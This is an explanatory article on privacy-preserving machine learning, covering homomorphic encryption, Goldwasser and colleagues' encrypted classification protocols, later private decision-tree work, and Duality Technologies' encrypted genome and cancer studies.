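# Shafi Goldwasser on privacy-preserving machine learning: encrypted classification and Duality Technologies

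## How a computer can work on data it cannot read

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a branch of computer science that looks for ways to train and use models on data that the people running the computer cannot read. In the standard example, a hospital has a model, built from past patients' records, that predicts whether someone will develop a certain disease. A patient wants a prediction but does not want to show the hospital her medical record. The hospital cannot give her the model, because it can leak information about the people whose records were used to build it, and HIPAA, a US health privacy law, restricts how the hospital may use the model. *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data* (Bost, Popa and colleagues, 2015) describes the ideal outcome, in which the two sides exchange messages, the patient learns one bit (yes or no), and neither side learns anything else about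 the other's input.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer with professorships at Berkeley and MIT, co-wrote that paper with three others. She began working with Silvio Micali in 1980, when both were graduate students at Berkeley, and according to MIT News their first encryption scheme grew out of toying with how to play poker securely over the telephone. The two shared the 2012 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Goldwasser also proved, with Michael Ben-Or and Avi Wigderson, that a group of people can compute any function of their private inputs while revealing only the result, as long as enough of them are honest. Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, lists her as co-founder and chief scientist on its *Meet Our Leadership* page.

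### What encryption hides and what it does not

People use "privacy" for several different aims in machine learning, and encryption serves only some of them.

During training, the aim is to hide the records from whoever runs the training algorithm. For instance, several hospitals might want to train a model on all their patients' records without any hospital showing its files to the others or to the company that does the computing. During inference, when someone applies the finished model to a new input, the aim is to hide the patient's record from the model's owner and the model from the patient. How the owner trained the model doesn't matter at this stage, so the hospital in the example could have trained its model on unencrypted records in the usual way.

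Neither aim limits what the finished model reveals. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford, Goldwasser gave the extreme example of a "model" that is just a list of everybody's data. Encrypting the records during training would not protect them in that case, because the model itself would reveal them. She called this a different problem and set it aside.

The usual answer to it is differential privacy, which bounds how much any one person's record can affect the output. A training algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

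Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including a given patient can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10 percent, so someone observing the model learns little about whether she was in the data. Algorithms meet this limit by adding random noise to their calculations, which makes the results somewhat less accurate.

Encryption can serve the training and inference aims but not the aim that differential privacy addresses, so Bost and colleagues call their work complementary to differential privacy. At inference, each answer also reveals a little about the model to the client, and a client who sends enough well-chosen queries may be able to reconstruct much of it, however good the encryption.

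### Adding under encryption

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a computer without the key can do nothing useful with the encrypted data except send it back. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on ciphertexts (encrypted data) and get an encrypted result without seeing the data. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry compares it to a locked glovebox used by a jeweller who distrusts her workers. She locks gold and diamonds inside, the workers assemble a ring through the gloves, and only she can open the box and take the ring out. He admits the analogy is flawed, partly because the workers can see what is in the box.

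*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) proposed a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time and is simple enough to work through by hand. The receiver picks two prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. In practice the primes have hundreds of digits, but this example uses 7 and 11, so N = 77. The receiver also publishes a number that is not a square modulo either prime. A number is a square modulo 7 if some whole number squared leaves the same remainder on division by 7. Leaving zero aside, the squares modulo 7 have remainders 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 have remainders 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The number 6 is on neither list, so the receiver can publish it.

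To encrypt a bit b, the sender picks a random number y and computes

c = y² · 6^b mod 77.

A 0 becomes a square and a 1 becomes a square times 6, which is not a square. With y = 2 the bit 1 becomes 24, and with y = 3 it becomes 54. The receiver, who knows the primes, divides 24 by 7 and gets remainder 3. Because 3 is not on the list, the receiver reads a 1.

Someone who knows neither the primes nor the bits can still multiply the two ciphertexts. The product, 1,296, is 64 modulo 77. Dividing 64 by 7 leaves 1, and dividing it by 11 leaves 9. Both remainders are squares, so the product decrypts to 0, which is the right answer for 1 XOR 1 (addition of bits without carrying). This works because the two factors of 6 multiply to 6², which is a square.

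The scheme also needs the random y. If the bit 1 always produced the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt a 1 herself with the public key and compare. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, set the standard that whatever an adversary can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, she could have worked out without the ciphertext. They proved that their scheme meets this standard if it is hard to tell squares from non-squares modulo N without knowing the factors of N, which is called the quadratic residuosity problem. (A quick public test exposes numbers that are squares modulo only one of the two primes, so 6 has to be a non-square modulo both.) Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The evidence is that mathematicians have found no efficient method since Gauss wrote about it in 1801.

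XOR on single bits does not get a hospital very far with blood pressure readings. Paillier (1999), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*, gave a scheme that adds whole numbers. The public key is again a product of two primes, n, together with a suitable number g, and a message m becomes

c = g^m · r^n mod n²

for a random r. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of g, so the result decrypts to the sum of the messages. With the toy values n = 15 and g = 16, the number 3 can encrypt to 53 and the number 4 to 214. Their product is 92 modulo 225, which decrypts to 7. Raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies the message inside by k.

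This is additively homomorphic encryption, and it is enough for part of the hospital's task. Suppose the patient sends encryptions of her measurements x₁, x₂ and so on. The hospital raises each ciphertext to the power of its own weight for that measurement and multiplies the results together. The product is an encryption of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, a risk score that the hospital cannot read. Checking whether the score passes a threshold takes more than addition, so in the 2015 protocols the two parties exchange further messages for that step.

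Paillier's scheme relies on it being hard to tell whether a number is an nth power modulo n², which he called the decisional composite residuosity assumption. Anyone who can factor n can tell. Paillier had "serious doubts" that the reverse is true, so it could in principle be possible to break the scheme without being able to factor n. A large quantum computer could factor n, which would break both this scheme and the 1982 one.

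### Adding and multiplying

A scheme that can both add and multiply encrypted bits can perform any computation of fixed length, because AND, NOT and OR gates are enough to build it. For bits x and y, AND is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and OR is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that such fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) might be possible but could not find a secure scheme. Gentry published the first one in 2009.

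His original construction used lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A simpler version, which he developed with van Dijk, Halevi and Goldwasser's former student Vinod Vaikuntanathan, uses only whole numbers, and it shows why FHE takes so much computation. The secret key is an odd number p, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the scheme adds a random multiple of p to a small random number, called the noise, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. For example, 712 (5 + 7 · 101) and 407 (3 + 4 · 101) both encrypt a 1. The key holder decrypts by subtracting the nearest multiple of 101 and checking whether what remains is odd or even.

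Adding the two ciphertexts gives 1,119, which is 8 more than a multiple of 101. Eight is even, so the result decrypts to 0, the correct answer for 1 XOR 1. Multiplying them gives 289,784, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101. Fifteen is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 AND 1. But multiplication has increased the noise from 5 and 3 to 15, and multiplying by 712 again increases it to 75. That is more than half of 101, so the nearest multiple of 101 is now above the number. The remainder becomes −26, which is even, and decryption returns 0 instead of 1.

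Real keys are far larger and leave room for more operations, but the noise eventually fills that room too. *A Survey on Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2017) reports that noise grows linearly with the number of additions and exponentially with the number of multiplications. Designers of encrypted computations therefore try to limit how many multiplications follow one another, and will rewrite a whole algorithm to remove a few.

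There are two ways to cope with the noise. A "leveled" scheme fixes the number of successive multiplications in advance and uses keys large enough to tolerate the noise they add, which makes every operation slower. The other way is bootstrapping, Gentry's main invention. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same message with the noise back at a low level. In the jewellery shop, the gloves stiffen after a minute of use, so the worker puts the box inside a fresh one that also holds the key to the first, opens it there and carries on. Bootstrapping removes the limit on multiplications, but each round requires a long encrypted computation.

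Encryption also slows searches for a reason unrelated to noise. Searching a sorted list of a million entries takes about twenty lookups on ordinary data. On encrypted data, the computer has to process all million entries because, as Gentry points out, skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant to the answer. Trusted hardware, a chip that decrypts and processes data inside a protected area, avoids most of these slowdowns, but users have to trust the chip.

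### Learning with errors

Most modern FHE schemes are based on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). If someone publishes exact equations about a secret list of numbers, anyone with enough of them can solve for the secret by ordinary elimination. LWE adds a small random error to each right-hand side. For example, if the secret is (3, 5), then 2 · 3 + 7 · 5 equals 7 modulo 17, but the published equation might be 2s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 8. Elimination multiplies and combines equations, which makes the errors grow until they hide the answer.

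Two unknowns are easy to find by trial, so real schemes use hundreds or thousands. Goldwasser told her University of Oxford audience that the best known algorithms for solving LWE take time exponential in the length of the secret, even on a quantum computer. She also stressed a result that links typical LWE instances to the hardest cases of an older problem, estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice. An efficient attack on LWE would therefore settle a question mathematicians have studied for decades. This is decent evidence that LWE is hard, but not proof, and researchers continue to attack lattice problems.

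LWE encryption hides the message in the right-hand side. The sender adds 8 (about half of 17) to the noisy value to send a 1, and adds nothing to send a 0. Here the noisy value is 8, so sending a 1 turns it into 16. The key holder computes the exact value, 7, and subtracts it from 16. The result, 9, is much closer to half of 17 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

Plain LWE takes up a lot of space because each equation needs its own list of random coefficients. A thousand equations in a thousand unknowns need a million of them. Ring-LWE starts from a single random list and produces the others by shifting it along, flipping the sign of each entry that wraps around the end. A thousand coefficients then replace the million, and encryption is much faster. The pattern may also give an attacker a weakness to exploit that plain LWE does not have. HElib, the leveled FHE library that Bost and colleagues used,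 relies on Ring-LWE.

### Who holds the key and who might cheat

When a patient asks for a prediction about herself, she can keep the decryption key. Training on pooled records is harder because someone has to decrypt the encrypted model at the end, and whoever can do that can also decrypt the records. Goldwasser's solution is to split the key so that each party holds one piece.

The secret is easy to split in LWE arithmetic. The secret (3, 5) is the sum, modulo 17, of (1, 9) and (2, 13), and neither piece alone reveals anything about it. To decrypt the ciphertext above, one party computes 2 · 1 + 7 · 9, which is 14 modulo 17, and the other computes 2 · 2 + 7 · 13, which is 10. These add up to 7 modulo 17, the value to subtract from 16. In practice each party also adds a little noise to its contribution, so that nobody can work out its piece of the key. Security now also depends on the holders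 not all colluding, which mathematics cannot check.

Secure two-party computation can use homomorphic encryption or garbled circuits, a technique from the mid-1980s. With a garbled circuit, one party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates, replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random labels, and encrypts each gate's table so that a pair of input labels unlocks exactly one output label. The other party receives one label for each input, works through the circuit gate by gate, and learns the final result without learning what the intermediate labels represent.

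Any security proof for such a protocol also depends on an assumption about how the parties might misbehave. An honest-but-curious, or passive, adversary follows the protocol but studies every message it receives for clues about the other party's input. An active adversary can deviate from the protocol in any way, including by sending malformed messages or running a different computation from the agreed one.

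The difference matters for homomorphic encryption because the property that allows computing also allows tampering. In the 1982 scheme, anyone can multiply the ciphertext 24 by the public number 6 to get 67 modulo 77. This flips the encrypted bit from 1 to 0, though the person who does it never learns either value. A dishonest hospital could alter a patient's data this way, or return the output of another model, and the encryption alone would not reveal it. Bost and colleagues prove their protocols secure only against passive adversaries.

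## The 2015 protocols for encrypted classification and their measured cost

Before 2015, most research on privacy in machine learning dealt with training, and the few systems for classification tended to reveal the model. Graepel, Lauter and Naehrig (2012) showed that a computing service could run simple learning algorithms on data encrypted with a leveled scheme, as long as the predictions were polynomials of low degree. Their client learns more about the model than a yes-or-no answer would reveal, because the final check of whether a score is above zero is slow under FHE. A 2013 system by Bos, Lauter and Naehrig hid the patient's record from the cloud but assumed that everyone knew the model. Bost and colleagues wanted to hide both the record and the model, so that the patient would learn only her class and the hospital would learn nothing.

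Their main idea was to build a library of parts instead of a separate protocol for each classifier. Many common classifiers need only dot products (weighted sums), comparisons, and argmax (finding the largest of several numbers). Bost and colleagues give a protocol for each of these, plus one that converts a ciphertext from one encryption scheme to another. The parts can accept and return encrypted values, so the output of one can feed the next. They prove each part secure, then combine the proofs using a general theorem about protocols that run one after another.

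### A score and its sign

Suppose the hospital's model gives one measurement the weight 3 and another the weight −2, and the patient's measurements are 4 and 5. Her score is 3 · 4 − 2 · 5 = 2, and a score of zero or more puts her in the at-risk class. The hospital encrypts its weights with Paillier's scheme and sends them to her. She raises each ciphertext to the power of her own measurement and multiplies the results:

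Enc(3)^4 · Enc(−2)^5 = Enc(12 − 10) = Enc(2).

Here the model travels in encrypted form, and the patient's measurements stay on her computer. She cannot read the weights or the score, because the hospital holds the key. (Real weights are rarely whole numbers, so the hospital first multiplies them by a large constant such as 2^52.)

She now has to find out whether the encrypted score is negative. Bost and colleagues adapt a comparison protocol by Thijs Veugen for this. If all scores lie between −8 and 7, she adds 8 under encryption, which turns a score of 2 into 10, and then needs to know whether the result is at least 8. She adds a random mask, say 23, and sends the sum to the hospital, which decrypts it and sees 33. In practice the mask is about 100 bits longer than the score, so the hospital learns practically nothing from the sum.

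The hospital splits 33 into 4 eights and a remainder of 1, and the patient splits 23 into 2 eights and a remainder of 7. Subtracting 23 from 33 leaves 4 − 2 = 2 eights, or one fewer if the patient's remainder is larger than the hospital's. Each side knows its own remainder, so they can compare the two with a garbled circuit. The patient's is larger, which leaves one eight, so the score is not negative. The two sides combine the counts of eights and the result of the comparison under encryption, and only the patient sees the answer.

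### The largest of several scores

With more than two classes, the patient computes one encrypted score per class and needs to know which is highest. If the scores are 1, 100 and 2, she should learn that the second class wins, but not by how much or which class was the runner-up.

She starts by shuffling the scores, say into the order 100, 2, 1. The two sides then compare the first pair, using a version of the comparison protocol that gives the hospital the result. The hospital learns that the first score is larger, but it can't tell which classes the two scores belong to because it doesn't know the shuffle.

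The patient knows the shuffle, so she must carry the winner into the next round without learning which score won. She adds a different random mask to each score, say 40 and 7, and sends the hospital encryptions of 140 and 9. The hospital can decrypt these, but the masks hide the scores. It encrypts the 140 again with fresh randomness so that she can't recognise it, and sends it back with an encrypted bit that marks the winner. She uses the encrypted bit to subtract the correct mask without learning which mask it was. The result is a new encryption of 100, which enters the next round against the remaining score, 1. At the end the hospital tells her that the winning score was in the first position, and she undoes the shuffle to get the second class.

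The protocol compares each remaining score once with the current maximum, so k classes need k − 1 comparisons. Comparing every pair would also hide the order from the patient, but for 24 classes it would take 276 comparisons instead of 23.

A Naive Bayes classifier uses the same argmax step. For each class, it multiplies the overall probability of the class by the probability of each of the patient's measurements within that class. Paillier's scheme can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply them, so the protocol uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum. In base 2, for example, 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/8 becomes −1 − 2 − 3 = −6. The hospital sends encrypted tables of scaled logarithms, with fewer than 3,600 entries in the cases Bost and colleagues tried. The patient picks out the entries for her values and adds them without decrypting them.

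### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. If the hospital followed the path for a particular patient, it would learn her answers. If the patient followed it, she would learn part of the tree. Bost and colleagues avoid this by turning the whole tree T into a single formula and evaluating all of it every time:

F(T) = b · F(T₁) + (1 − b) · F(T₀).

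Here b is the answer to the top question (1 for yes, 0 for no), and T₁ and T₀ are the subtrees below "yes" and "no". The F of a leaf is its class number.

For example, suppose the top question is whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140. If it isn't, the patient is in class 1, and if it is, the next question is whether the patient is over 60, with class 3 for yes and class 2 for no. The formula is b₁ · (b₂ · 3 + (1 − b₂) · 2) + (1 − b₁) · 1. A 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so the paths not taken contribute zero and the result is 1 · (0 + 2) + 0 = 2.

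This time the patient holds the keys and the hospital does the computing. For each question, the two sides compare her value with the hospital's threshold, and the hospital gets the answer encrypted under Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 scheme. That scheme can add bits but not multiply them, so the hospital has to move each answer to a leveled FHE scheme. It XORs a random bit onto the ciphertext and sends the result to the patient. She decrypts it to a bit that looks random to her, encrypts that bit under the FHE scheme and sends it back. The hospital then removes its random bit.

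The hospital also has to keep the number of successive multiplications low. Multiplying 16 factors one at a time takes 15 successive multiplications. Multiplying the factors in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only four rounds, because the products within a round do not depend on one another. Bost and colleagues also pack all the bits of a class number into one ciphertext, so the hospital evaluates the formula once instead of once per bit.

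### Running times

The tests ran on two desktop computers with 2.66 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory each. The machines were on the same network, so Bost and colleagues added delay to simulate a 40 ms round trip. They used 1024-bit keys for the additively homomorphic schemes and 80-bit security for the FHE, meaning the best known attack should take about 2^80 operations. The models came from public datasets on breast cancer, credit approval, hearing disorders and nursery school applications, and from an earlier study of heart traces (ECGs).

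| Classifier | Data | Size | Running time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Breast cancer | 30 weights | 0.204 s | 36 kB |
| Linear | Credit approval | 47 weights | 0.217 s | 40 kB |
| Naive Bayes | Breast cancer | 2 classes, 9 features | 0.48 s | 72 kB |
| Naive Bayes | Nursery | 5 classes, 9 features | 1.4 s | 151 kB |
| Naive Bayes | Hearing | 24 classes, 70 features | 3.8 s | 1,911 kB |
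| Decision tree | Nursery | 4 nodes | 2.4 s | 2,639 kB |
| Decision tree | ECG | 6 nodes | 9.8 s | 3,555 kB |

The paper describes these times as "milliseconds to a few seconds", which is fair for most of the table but generous for the ECG tree. It lists times for the stages of the tree protocol without a total, and they add up to 2.36 and 9.75 seconds. Bost and colleagues give totals of 2.3 and 9.8 seconds on their conference slides and note that the steps ran in sequence but could run in parallel.

 

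For the ECG tree, switching the six answers between encryption schemes took 7.4 seconds, while evaluating the formula under FHE took only 0.9. In the linear test on breast cancer data, the two computers spent about 90 of the 204 ms computing and the rest communicating. A patient with a slower connection would therefore wait longer, even with a fast computer.

Bost and colleagues also compared their ECG tree with the 2009 study by Barni and others that supplied the data and relied on garbled circuits. They report being more than three times as fast on the server and slightly faster on the client, but sending 32 times as much data. The client result is doubtful because they scaled up the older times by 3/2.3 to allow for the older study's faster processors, yet give their own processor speed as 2.66 GHz. Scaling by 3/2.66 instead puts the older client at about 2.26 seconds, slightly faster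 than their 2.30.

The comparison with general-purpose tools for secure computation is more lopsided. On the nursery data, the smallest Naive Bayes problem, the tools ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB. After Bost and colleagues cut the problem from five classes to three, preparing the circuit took more than two hours and each classification took 413 seconds. They call this about 500 times slower than their own protocol on the full problem. Their figures give a ratio of about 460 for computing time alone, or about 290 if network delay is included for their protocol. Both ratios are very large, but they reflect the tools available at the time.

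### What a client can still learn

The conference paper sketches the security proofs and leaves the full versions to an extended paper. Bost and colleagues posted the extended paper in May 2014 and last revised it in January 2015. As of April 2024, its record showed no later correction. Bost, Popa and Tu also released their code, *Implementation of "Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data"*, under an open-source licence.

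The proofs assume that both sides follow the protocol. A patient who doesn't can learn the linear classifier's weights. She holds an encryption of the weight 3, and instead of her score she can submit Enc(3) · Enc(−k) to the sign check, for any k, and learn whether the weight is at least k. By halving the range of possible values each time, she can find a 64-bit weight in about 64 runs.

She can also copy the model without cheating. With the weights 3 and −2, the input (4, 5) scores 2 and the input (4, 7) scores −2. Trying values in between shows that the answer changes at (4, 6), so the weights are in the ratio 3 to −2, which is enough to reproduce every answer. For a model with 30 weights, finding 30 boundary points with 20 queries each would take 600 queries, or about two minutes at 204 ms per query. Encryption does not prevent this and may make it harder to catch, since the hospital can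 count her queries but can't see that the inputs are unusual.

Tramèr and colleagues described attacks of this kind in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). *Level Up* (2023), a protocol for private decision trees, cites that paper. A hospital can limit the number of queries per patient, or train the model in a way that limits what it reveals about individual records. In *Privately Evaluating Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2016), Wu, Feng and colleagues recommend combining such training with private evaluation.

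### Later protocols

Wu and colleagues also showed that evaluating a decision tree privately does not require FHE. In their protocol, the server randomly swaps the branches below each node and pads the tree with dummy nodes, so the client can see the outcomes of the comparisons without learning what they mean. The client works out which leaf the outcomes lead to and fetches its value by oblivious transfer, a protocol that delivers one item from a list without revealing to the sender which one. The protocol is faster, but the client learns the depth of the tree and the number of real nodes.

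Their second version also holds up against active cheating. A dishonest client learns nothing extra about the model and a dishonest server learns nothing about the client's data, though the server can still return a wrong answer. On the ECG tree the protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Security level | Client computing | Server computing | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bost and colleagues | 80 bits | 2.30 s | 1.72 s | 3,555 kB |
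| Wu and colleagues, passive | 128 bits | 0.14 s | 0.16 s | 102 kB |
| Wu and colleagues, active | 128 bits | 0.19 s | 0.95 s | 660 kB |

The machines were similar but not identical. Even so, the newer protocols were faster at a higher security level, which suggests that the 2015 tree design was inefficient.

Trees with four and six nodes are also very small. Wu and colleagues tested trees with more than 10,000 nodes, which took minutes. Protection against cheating adds more overhead as trees deepen. On a housing dataset with a tree of depth 13, the version without this protection took 4 seconds, while the version with it took 357 seconds and 256 MB. *Mostree* (2023) addresses this overhead with a protocol that resists active cheating and whose communication grows more slowly than the tree.

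Bost and colleagues had listed reducing the interaction between client and server as future work, and other researchers later did this. Joye and Petitcolas (2019), in *PINFER*, gave protocols for logistic regression and support vector machines that need only additively homomorphic encryption. *Non-Interactive Private Decision Tree Evaluation* (2019) presented the first decision tree protocol in which the client sends one encrypted input, receives one encrypted result and can go offline in between.

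Encrypted classification with neural networks developed separately. CryptoNets, which Microsoft researchers published in 2016, evaluated a small network on encrypted images of handwritten digits. It used only low-degree polynomials, as Graepel and colleagues had in 2012, and so replaced the network's usual non-linear step with squaring. It could process thousands of images at once, but a single image took as long as a full batch, about four minutes.

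Later tree protocols evaluate forests, which combine the answers of many trees. *SilentWood* (2024) reports evaluating boosted forests 1.8 to 41.9 times faster than rival protocols, and *Kangaroo* (2025) reports an average of about 60 ms per tree for large random forests over a simulated long-distance network.

By November 2026, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Dyadic Path Encoding for Efficient Non-Interactive Private Decision Tree Evaluation*, treated feasibility as settled and worked on speed. In the one-message setting they study, the server normally performs one bootstrapping operation per leaf to find the right answer. Their method handles two neighbouring leaves with one operation, so a full tree of depth 4 needs 8 operations instead of 16. This made evaluating a single tree 1.5 to 1.9 times faster at depths 1 to 4. Deeper trees require larger ciphertexts, which cancel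 the speedup.

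## Studies on genomic and hospital data, and the record of Duality Technologies

The 2015 protocols ran on small public datasets. Goldwasser's later studies used larger ones and, in one case, records taken directly from a hospital. She wrote these studies with colleagues from Duality Technologies, a company she and four others founded at the end of 2016. According to *Walmart, Microsoft, AT&T-Backed Foundry Invests Millions in Encryption Pioneer* (Hackett, 2018), its first members called it Genome Safe because they saw a market in health records and DNA. They soon noticed similar uses in finance and insurance and changed the name.

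Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the chief cryptographer, teaches at MIT and co-invented BGV, the encryption scheme that the HElib library used by Bost and colleagues implements. Kurt Rohloff, the chief technology officer, co-founded PALISADE, an open-source library for homomorphic encryption. Rina Shainski, a former venture capitalist, chairs the company. She helped bring in Alon Kaufman, the fifth founder and the company's chief executive, who had led data science at the security company RSA.

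In November 2018 Duality announced a $4 million funding round led by Team8, a venture firm founded by former leaders of an Israeli military intelligence unit. The round had closed in May, when the company also received a grant from the US National Institutes of Health for work on private genome analysis. According to Duality, its board now includes people from Intel Capital, LG Technology Ventures and Sumeru Equity Partners.

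PALISADE's developers released a successor, OpenFHE, in 2022. Anyone can read the code of both libraries, so outsiders can check the encryption, but not the commercial software that Duality builds on top.

### A genome study under encryption

A genome-wide association study looks for places in DNA where people with a disease tend to differ from people without it. It usually tests hundreds of thousands of single-letter differences, called SNPs, one by one. Outside the sex chromosomes, everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, so a person carries a given variant zero, one or two times.

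Suppose 1,000 patients carry 600 copies of a variant out of a possible 2,000, and 1,000 healthy people carry 500. The allelic χ² test measures how surprising this gap would be if the variant had nothing to do with the disease:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here a = 600 and b = 1,400 are the patients' copies with and without the variant, c = 500 and d = 1,500 are the healthy people's, and N = 4,000 is the total. The result is about 12.5. Chance alone produces a value this high about once in 2,500 tests, which would be persuasive if the study tested only one variant. But in a study of 500,000 variants, about 200 would reach that value by chance, so geneticists usually want a value of about 30. With the same proportions, reaching 30 would take about 2.4 times as many people, which is why hospitals want to pool their data.

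The counting suits homomorphic encryption. Each patient gets the number 1 and each healthy person gets 0. Multiplying that number by the person's copies of the variant, then adding up the results, gives the number of copies among patients. Each person's multiplication is separate from everyone else's, so the noise stays low however many people take part.

Blatt, Gusev and colleagues (2020), in *Secure large-scale genome-wide association studies using homomorphic encryption*, ran such a study on real data from more than 25,000 people, keeping each person's data encrypted throughout. Goldwasser was one of the four authors, and the US National Human Genome Research Institute was among the listed funders. They used a single secret key instead of a shared one, so participants have to trust its holder not to decrypt their genetic data along with the results.

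The encrypted results were practically the same as the unencrypted ones. Gusev's (2025) slides, *Secure large-scale genome-wide association studies using homomorphic encryption*, which share the paper's title, list χ² values for eight variants computed both ways. The values range from 6.72 to 263.13, and each pair agrees to two decimal places.

The study's best-known figure, a running time of 5.6 hours for 100,000 people and 500,000 variants, is an extrapolation. The dataset in Gusev's slides had about 26,000 people and 260,000 variants, or about one-seventh as much data. The extrapolation is probably sound, since the server does the same work for every variant whatever the data look like. Blatt and colleagues also give a time of 11 minutes on 31 servers, which is 5.6 hours divided by 31 and so assumes that the work splits almost perfectly among them.

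The 5.6 hours also apply only to the simple test above, which cannot adjust for age, sex or ancestry. Real studies usually adjust for these, because a variant that is more common in one ancestry group can look like a cause of any disease that is more common in that group. Logistic regression can make these adjustments, but Gusev puts the time it takes at 234 hours, or nearly ten days, for a study of the same size. This may still be acceptable for a project whose participants take years to recruit.

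Blatt and colleagues say their method is more than ten times faster than the best earlier one, which used secure multiparty computation, in which several servers hold masked pieces of the data and exchange messages throughout the calculation. Gusev gives a time of 193 hours for the earlier method on the larger problem, which would make the encrypted version about 34 times faster. But *Collaborative Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Oncological Data using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Geva, Gusev and colleagues, 2023) gives a time of about 37 hours for the earlier method with the same number of people and variants, which reduces the advantage to less than sevenfold. The four people who wrote the 2020 study also worked on the 2023 one.

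Even the smaller advantage differs greatly from what researchers had expected. Gusev cites a 2017 paper in *Science* for the view that homomorphic encryption would be 5,000 to 10,000 times slower than multiparty computation. Other researchers have since combined several kinds of secure computation to run genome studies on data from 410,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database.

### Cancer records held in different places

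Collaboration is harder when two institutions hold different facts about the same patients than when they pool records of different patients. Geva and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, which has detailed genetic data but only rough billing codes for treatment, with no record of dosage or response. Hospitals often have the treatment details but no genetic data. To study whether a mutation affects how well a drug works, researchers need to link the two datasets without either side revealing who its patients are.

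Their method gives each patient a code that depends on a secret from each institution. For example, suppose a patient has the ID number 2, the hospital's secret is 3, the biobank's secret is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The hospital computes 2³ = 8 and sends it to the biobank, which computes 8⁵ and gets 16. For its own record of the patient, the biobank computes 2⁵ = 9 and sends it to the hospital, which computes 9³ and also gets 16. A third party can match the two records by the code 16 without knowing the ID.

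The real protocol does this with points on an elliptic curve, shuffles the records and inserts random identifiers. With two institutions, the party doing the matching learns how many patients they have in common, but the institutions learn nothing about the overlap. The same patient must always get the same code, so this step can't use the randomness that Goldwasser and Micali built into their encryption in 1982. The matching also has to be exact, so a mistyped ID number drops the patient from the study.

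The medical data travel separately under homomorphic encryption. The institutions share the decryption key, so neither can open the combined records alone.

Geva and colleagues tested their software on two datasets. The first came from the Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center and had 24 variables for each of 623 patients with colorectal cancer. All had taken the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin, and some had also used cannabis. The analysts compared the two groups' survival using a Kaplan–Meier curve. This method estimates the share of patients still alive at each point in time, even when some leave the study early.

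If one of ten patients dies in week 5, estimated survival on the curve falls to 9/10. If two patients then leave the study and one of the remaining seven dies in week 8, it falls to 9/10 · 6/7, or about 0.77. Each estimate is the previous one multiplied by a new fraction, so under encryption small errors build up along the curve. In the Tel Aviv data the error grew with time but stayed below 0.00000005. Geva and colleagues warn that the comparison has no clinical significance, since they ran it only to test the software.

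The encrypted survival analysis took about three minutes, and the simpler statistics took less than half a minute. Geva and colleagues compare these times with an estimated 10 hours for a statistician to anonymise and analyse the raw data. The comparison overstates the time saved by encryption, because the 10 hours are mostly human work, while the three minutes include only computing time. Someone still had to remove missing values and put the data into a standard form before encrypting them.

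The second dataset came from two published trials of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab in 1,006 patients with advanced kidney cancer. Because earlier work had already analysed it, Geva and colleagues knew what the encrypted analysis should find. It reproduced the survival benefit of nivolumab over an older drug (p = 0.001) and the longer time without progression among nivolumab patients with mutations in a gene called PBRM1 (p = 0.006). It found no significant difference between men and women, as expected. The errors and times were as follows:

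| Statistic | Largest relative error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0 | 1.2 s |
| Mean | 0.000000000003 | 1.6 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.0000002 | 2.5 s |
| t-tests | 0.000000002 | about 3 s |
| χ² test | 0.000000002 | 6.7 s |
| Median | 0 | 21.7 s |
| Survival curves and log-rank tests | 0.000007 | 21 to 80 s |

The counts are exact because they were computed with BFV, an encryption scheme for whole numbers. The other results were computed with CKKS, a scheme for decimals, and its noise left errors in the last digits that would be too small to matter to a doctor.

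Logistic regression was the most demanding test. It combines a patient's data into a weighted score s and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Homomorphic encryption can only add and multiply, so the software must approximate this curve with a polynomial. A low-degree polynomial takes little computation, but it follows the curve only over a limited range, beyond which its output rises above 1 or falls below 0. An earlier team had used a cubic for scores between −8 and 8. Geva and colleagues found that another large dataset needed a range of −32 to 32 and a polynomial of degree 32 or more. Encrypted software tuned to one dataset can therefore fail on the next, and because the data is encrypted, nobody can inspect it to find the cause.

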